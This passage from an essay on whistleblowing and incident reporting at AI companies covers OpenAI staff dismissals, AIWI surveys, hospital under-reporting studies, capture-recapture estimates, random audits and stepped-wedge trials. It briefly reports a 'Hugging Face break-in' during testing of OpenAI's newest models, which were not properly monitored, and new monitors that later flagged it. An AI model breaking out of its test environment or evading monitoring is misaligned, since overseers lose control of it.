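The value of this depends on what employees may tell the evaluator. An employee who has to clear every conversation with a lawyer will say little. A company can also reduce evaluators' access. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI three days before Altman's promise, citing reports that the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to restrict evaluators' access further or to end its work with METR.

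Staff would be safest if OpenAI treated anything they told an approved evaluator in good faith as an internal report. The policy would then protect them even if they said too much, and OpenAI would hold the evaluator, not the employee, responsible for keeping the information secret. An employee could still abuse this by handing over files unrelated to safety, so the rule would need limits that staff could read before talking to an evaluator.

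### What anyone has measured

AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* rates six AI companies on whether they publish the results of their whistleblowing systems, such as the number of reports, their outcomes or how many of the people who made them later left. None of the six did, though Anthropic had informally given METR some information about how much people used its system. Asking companies to publish such results is not unreasonable, since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

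There is little good survey evidence either. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and says a large share didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected a report would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The MBA students told Milliken and colleagues something similar two decades earlier. Another AIWI respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone attended training on how to report.

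AIWI doesn't say on that page how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The answers are therefore useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but not as evidence of how common each one is.

Some staff seem willing to speak in public if enough others join them. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition calling for ways to pace AI development. A company can't easily punish 394 people, so signing such a petition is much safer than being the only person to report a skipped test. But managers learn much less from a petition about the future of AI, because it doesn't identify any particular failure.

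AIWI has also collected 22 cases of insiders at AI and other technology companies who spoke up. Six gave their names, and AIWI found that the company changed something in all six cases. Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking answers within Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against the project, which Google abandoned. Shane Jones warned about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale.

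AIWI picked its 22 cases from more than 70, and people tend to hear about a whistleblower because something changed, so six out of six cannot be treated as a success rate. The benefits went mostly to people other than the whistleblowers. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still unemployed when AIWI described his case.

The other 16 cases reached the public through anonymous comments to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. AIWI points out that anonymous reports had far outpaced named ones in a single year. That may be because staff trusted internal channels less, or because more journalists were calling them. Anonymity is also becoming harder to keep. In one of the cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages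 and documents to identify who had access to the leaked information.

In the most informative case, an internal warning reached executives. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told them months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

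OpenAI later built new monitors, replayed the incident through them, and said they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours in advance. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers knew what they were looking for, but the result suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness that the company was able to fix. A hotline or a ban on retaliation would not have helped them, because they had already told the right people, who put the launch schedule first.

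SB 53 should produce the first official numbers. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of the reports received from employees the Act covers. The totals won't include concerns raised only within a company, and a low total will be ambiguous, as with any count of reports.

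## How can an organisation tell whether its reporting has improved?

An organisation needs an estimate of unreported events to interpret a count of reports. Hospitals can make this estimate because a patient's chart records much of what went wrong, whether or not anyone filed a report.

### Checking reports against patients' charts

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, compared three ways of finding harm to 795 patients at three large American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an order for an antidote, and a doctor confirmed any harm they found. The researchers also screened the patients' discharge codes automatically and checked the hospitals' own reporting systems. Of the 393 harmful events found in total, chart review found 354, the discharge codes 35 and staff reports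 four, or about 1%. Staff had reported none of the eight events that ended in death.

These hospitals had won outside recognition for their safety work, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers counted any injury from medical care that needed further attention, even if nobody could have prevented it, and staff may not think such injuries need reporting. All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the chart-review method and partly funded the study.

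The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that hospital staff reported a higher share of harmful events, an estimated 14%. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), doctors identified harmful events from the records of Medicare patients, and investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them. Of 293 events, staff had reported 40, including only two of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability.

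Hospital administrators hardly mentioned fear in their explanations. They thought staff hadn't seen 62% of the events as reportable, often because there was no obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported. Administrators may prefer to blame confusion rather than fear, but confusion would help to explain why staff reported every fall and only one of 17 events involving catheters. If the administrators are right, most of the gap arose because staff didn't recognise events as reportable, and promising not to punish anyone would do little to close it.

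The rise from 1% to 14% doesn't mean that reporting improved, because the two studies covered different patients and defined harm differently. The HHS inspector general's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, doesn't show that reporting improved either. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%), but this includes events that they found through chart reviews and electronic monitoring, so staff may have been no more willing to report than before.

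### Estimating what everyone missed

Chart reviewers miss events too. Biologists had a similar problem counting wild animals, and solved it by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turned up in a second catch.

Suppose a company's automatic logs record 40 incidents in a quarter, staff report 30, and 12 are in both. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 40 logged incidents, or 30%. If they were just as likely to report the incidents missing from the logs, their 30 reports are 30% of the total, so

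total = logged × reported ÷ both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The company then introduces a new reporting scheme and repeats the calculation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the logs | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents staff reported | 30 | 45 |
| Incidents in both | 12 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 75 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 30% | 60% |
| Estimated incidents in neither | 42 | 14 |

Reports rose by half while incidents fell by a quarter. A manager looking only at the reports would think safety had got worse, and one looking only at the logs would see no change.

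### When the two sources overlap too much

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that staff are equally likely to report an incident whether or not it appears in the logs. This is often false. For example, if a whole system crashes, the logs record it and everybody reports it.

A company might have 20 obvious incidents and 80 subtle ones. The logs record 16 of the obvious incidents, staff report 15, and 12 are in both. Of the subtle ones, the logs record 24, staff report 20, and six are in both. The totals are 40 logged, 35 reported and 18 in both, which gives an estimate of 78 incidents instead of the true 100. The estimated reporting rate is 45%, but the true rate is 35%. Obvious incidents are more likely to be both logged and reported, which increases the overlap, so the company underestimates its incidents and overestimates its candour.

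It can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group. Here that gives exactly 20 and 80. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, did this with real workplace injuries in Sweden in 2013. The national register held 70,063 injuries and an insurer's records held 44,075, with 31,189 in both. They estimated that both sources had missed 18.1% of injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, 8.9% of those that led to an outpatient visit and 3.4% of those that put someone in hospital. (Their overall estimate of missing injuries is 13,522, although the simple formula gives about 16,000 from the same counts.)

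The estimate can also be too high. An engineer who knows that an alarm has already recorded a fault may not bother to report it, which reduces the overlap between the sources and raises the estimate. With only two sources, a company can't tell from the numbers whether its estimate is too high or too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources.

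The example above contains a warning sign. The logs contained 12 of the 30 incidents that staff reported before the scheme (40%) and 24 of the 45 they reported afterwards (53%), although nobody had improved the logs. The rise might be chance, or the scheme might mainly have encouraged staff to report incidents that had set off an alarm. If the logs still record 40% of all incidents, there are still 100 incidents, and the reporting rate has risen to 45%, not 60%.

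Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, suggest reporting a range that allows for such links between sources. If the odds that staff report an incident could be up to three times as high when it is also in the logs, the total number of incidents is between 100 and 184 before the scheme and between 75 and 103 after it. The reporting rate is between 16% and 30% before, and between 44% and 60% after. So the company can be fairly confident that staff report a larger share of incidents, but it can't rule out that just as many incidents happen as before.

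The conclusion is the same after allowing for chance. *Hepatitis A surveillance* sets out a version of the formula for small counts. Here it gives 97 incidents before the scheme (95% interval 65 to 129) and 74 after it (95% interval 62 to 87). These intervals overlap a lot, so the difference may be due to chance. But the rise in the share of logged incidents that staff reported, from 12 in 40 to 24 in 40, is unlikely to be.

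### Auditing a random sample

A company can make the sources independent by using a random sample as one of them. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, explain that this works even if the other source is badly unrepresentative, as staff reports usually are. In their example, they used a random sample of 200 breast cancer patients to help estimate the number of recurrences in the Atlanta area.

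An AI company could do the same with records of its model tests. Suppose it runs 1,000 tests in a quarter and staff report incidents in 30 of them. Auditors then pick 100 tests at random and examine them thoroughly. If they find seven unreported incidents, the company can expect about 70 across all 1,000 tests, for a total of about 100 including the 30 reported. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 150. Auditing 400 tests would narrow that range to roughly 80 to 120 but take four times as much work.

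*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) advises choosing the sample after voluntary reporting has closed, so that the choice can't affect who comes forward. The auditors also have to recognise every incident in the tests they examine, which is hard if the company doesn't yet understand how its models fail.

Audits can't find concerns that left no record. For example, if an engineer privately thinks a test is too easy but doesn't report that risk, auditors will find no incident and no log of the engineer's silence.

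### Other measures and how they mislead

Companies can collect several cheaper measures of candour, but each can improve for bad reasons or worsen for good ones.

| Measure | Hopeful sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to report | Shorter delays | People who finally report old incidents make the average delay longer |
| Share of reports about the reporter's own errors | A larger share | The share also rises if people stop reporting problems they notice elsewhere |
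| Severity mix | More minor events for each serious one | Staff may file trivial reports or describe serious events as minor |
| Share of reporters who give their names | A larger share | The share also rises if frightened people stop reporting altogether |

The share of reporters who give their names is easier to interpret alongside the numbers behind it. If 20 of 25 reporters give their names in one year, and 30 of 60 do so after the company opens an anonymous hotline, the share falls from 80% to 50%, even though ten more people give their names and 25 more report anonymously.

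A company can also follow what happens to people after they report. It could compare their pay, promotions and departures over two years with those of colleagues in similar jobs. This might reveal quiet retaliation that a check after 30 days would miss. But some people report a problem because they expect to lose their job and want legal protection, and their later dismissal may have nothing to do with the report. The comparison also leaves out anonymous reporters. It requires a list of everyone else who reported, which would put them at risk if the wrong people saw it, so an outside researcher should probably hold the list.

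Surveys can reach people who never reported anything, but frightened staff may not trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment lets them answer without admitting to anything directly. Half the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and say only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four statements plus "I kept quiet about a safety problem this year". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of staff kept quiet.

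The method needs a lot of people. With 200 in each group and a typical spread of answers, the true figure behind the 30% estimate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so a company of 400 could easily miss a real improvement. The method also doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that every statement applies to them.

### Hotlines and lawsuits

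If more reports help managers fix problems early, companies that receive more should get into less trouble later. Stubben and Welch tested this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

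CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, covering about 900 companies. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five in six others do. Companies with higher hotline use were not reported to outside regulators more often.

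This is good evidence that a busy hotline doesn't prove a company is bad. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both promote their hotlines and avoid breaking the law. Companies with heavier hotline use were also older and more profitable. The findings also provide little evidence about technical risks, since 55% of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8% were about workplace safety.

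Stubben and Welch also talked to compliance officers, many of whom said that their executives aimed for zero reports. In an article that NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* reproduces, they point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about the hotline. (NAVEX sells hotlines and supplied the data for the study, so it has an interest in the result.)

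### Introducing a scheme team by team

A company can test its own scheme by introducing it to different teams at different times. If it has 12 teams, for example, it could start the scheme in two of them each quarter, choosing the order at random. Every quarter, it compares the teams that already have the scheme with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

Comparing each team only with its own past would be much less reliable. If a rival has a widely publicised accident in spring, reporting may rise everywhere, and the rise will look like an effect of the scheme in teams that started it then. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* warns that time is always a problem in these trials, because more teams have the scheme in the later periods. The analysis has to allow for changes over time that the scheme didn't cause.

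*Translating staff experience into organisational improvement* (Pannick, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-documented trial of this kind to measure incident reporting, on seven wards in two English hospitals. Staff held a short daily meeting about problems from the previous 24 hours. A facilitator took unresolved problems to managers and told staff the outcome. In months when wards did this thoroughly, they filed 1.28 to 1.79 times as many incident reports, depending on the type.

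That comparison is partly circular. A month counted as thorough only if the ward met on at least 75% of working days and recorded more problems than the median. Staff who record many problems in meetings may well file many incident reports too, with or without the scheme. The hospitals also chose the order in which wards joined according to when senior staff felt ready. Overall, patients on wards that had adopted the scheme were more likely to stay in hospital longer than expected, after adjusting for other differences. They were less likely to do so in the thorough months.

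Randomising the order would have removed some of these doubts, but managers often resist it. In *An opportunistic evaluation of a routine service improvement project to reduce falls*, a hospital planned to introduce a programme to 36 wards, but a senior manager ruled that 17 were unsuitable for randomisation. She also felt it would be wrong to delay a programme she expected to help patients. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* reasonably answers that the design suits organisations that can't start everywhere at once anyway. Some sites must then start last, and drawing lots is at least as fair as letting a manager choose the order.

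The falls project also measured success by the number of falls staff reported. If the programme made nurses pay more attention to falls, it could have prevented some and still raised the number reported. A trial of a reporting scheme should instead audit a random sample of work from every team, including teams still waiting to join the scheme, and compare their reporting rates.

#### Too few teams

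If four teams start the scheme one at a time, there are 24 possible orders. The best possible result is that the actual order makes the scheme look better than any of the other 23 would, and that would happen by chance one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. With three teams there are only six orders, so the best possible result would happen by chance about 17% of the time. A company with three teams can still learn something from such a trial, but shouldn't expect proof.

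*How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) recommends matching similar teams before drawing lots when there are few teams. For example, a company might pair its two largest teams so that one starts early and the other late.

#### Spillover

A team that is still waiting for the scheme may start to report more because it has heard about it from colleagues. If both groups start at 10 reports, and the scheme raises this to 20 in teams that have it while word of it raises the waiting teams to 15, the comparison shows a gain of five instead of ten. Pannick and colleagues suspected a similar effect, because their project also won management support for wards that hadn't started. A company could randomise whole sites instead of teams that share an office, but it would have fewer units to compare.

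A dismissal during the trial could affect every team at once. The comparison between teams would then show no change, even if employees across the company had become more frightened.

#### Gaming

Once managers know how the company measures reporting, they can raise the score without improving reporting. In the example with the logs, staff could get a perfect score by reporting only the 40 incidents that the logs had recorded. The formula would then give 40 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40 incidents and a reporting rate of 100%, even though 60 other incidents would still be unknown to anyone in charge.

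A random audit is harder to game because staff don't know in advance which work the auditors will examine. Staff could still leave things out of the records. Tying anyone's bonus to the estimated rate could cause the same problems as bonuses for low injury counts, so it would be safer not to.

#### Events too rare to count

If a company has one very serious incident every five years on average, it has a 14% chance of going ten years without one even if nothing improves. That chance falls to 5% only over about 15 years, which is too long for any trial of a reporting scheme.

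The company has to study near misses and smaller failures instead, and hope that people who report those would also report the early signs of something worse. The inspector general's finding of two reports in 18 very serious cases suggests that this is far from certain. The company could also plant harmless faults and count how many of them staff report, much as companies send their employees fake phishing emails. If staff report 12 of 20 planted faults, the reporting rate is 60%, and nobody has to estimate the total number of faults. But a planted fault isn't anyone's embarrassing mistake, so this tests alertness better than courage, and staff may resent being tricked.

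### What a company could publish

Most of the useful figures about internal reports don't identify anyone, although companies often cite confidentiality as a reason to publish nothing. A large company could publish yearly totals for a few broad categories, how long it took to respond, how many reports led to an investigation and how many led to a change. HHS OIG published similar figures for the hospitals, showing that 28 of the 40 reported events led to investigations and five led to policy changes. A company could also publish its estimated reporting rate if it explains the method and gives the margin of error.

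Published figures can reveal who made a report when groups are small. If one of a company's tables shows 12 reports for a research division and another shows 11 for the division without its four-person testing team, readers can work out that someone on that team made a report. The company should combine groups until each is large enough to protect reporters' identities, and check new tables against those it has already published. It should also leave out exact dates, job titles and the reporters' own words.

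Outside researchers could see more than the public does. NAVEX let Stubben and Welch analyse its records through a secure system, but withheld reporters' own words and anything that identified the people involved. An AI company could give researchers similar access and let them publish without its approval. If the company could block publication, readers couldn't tell whether it had held back results from years when reporting got worse.
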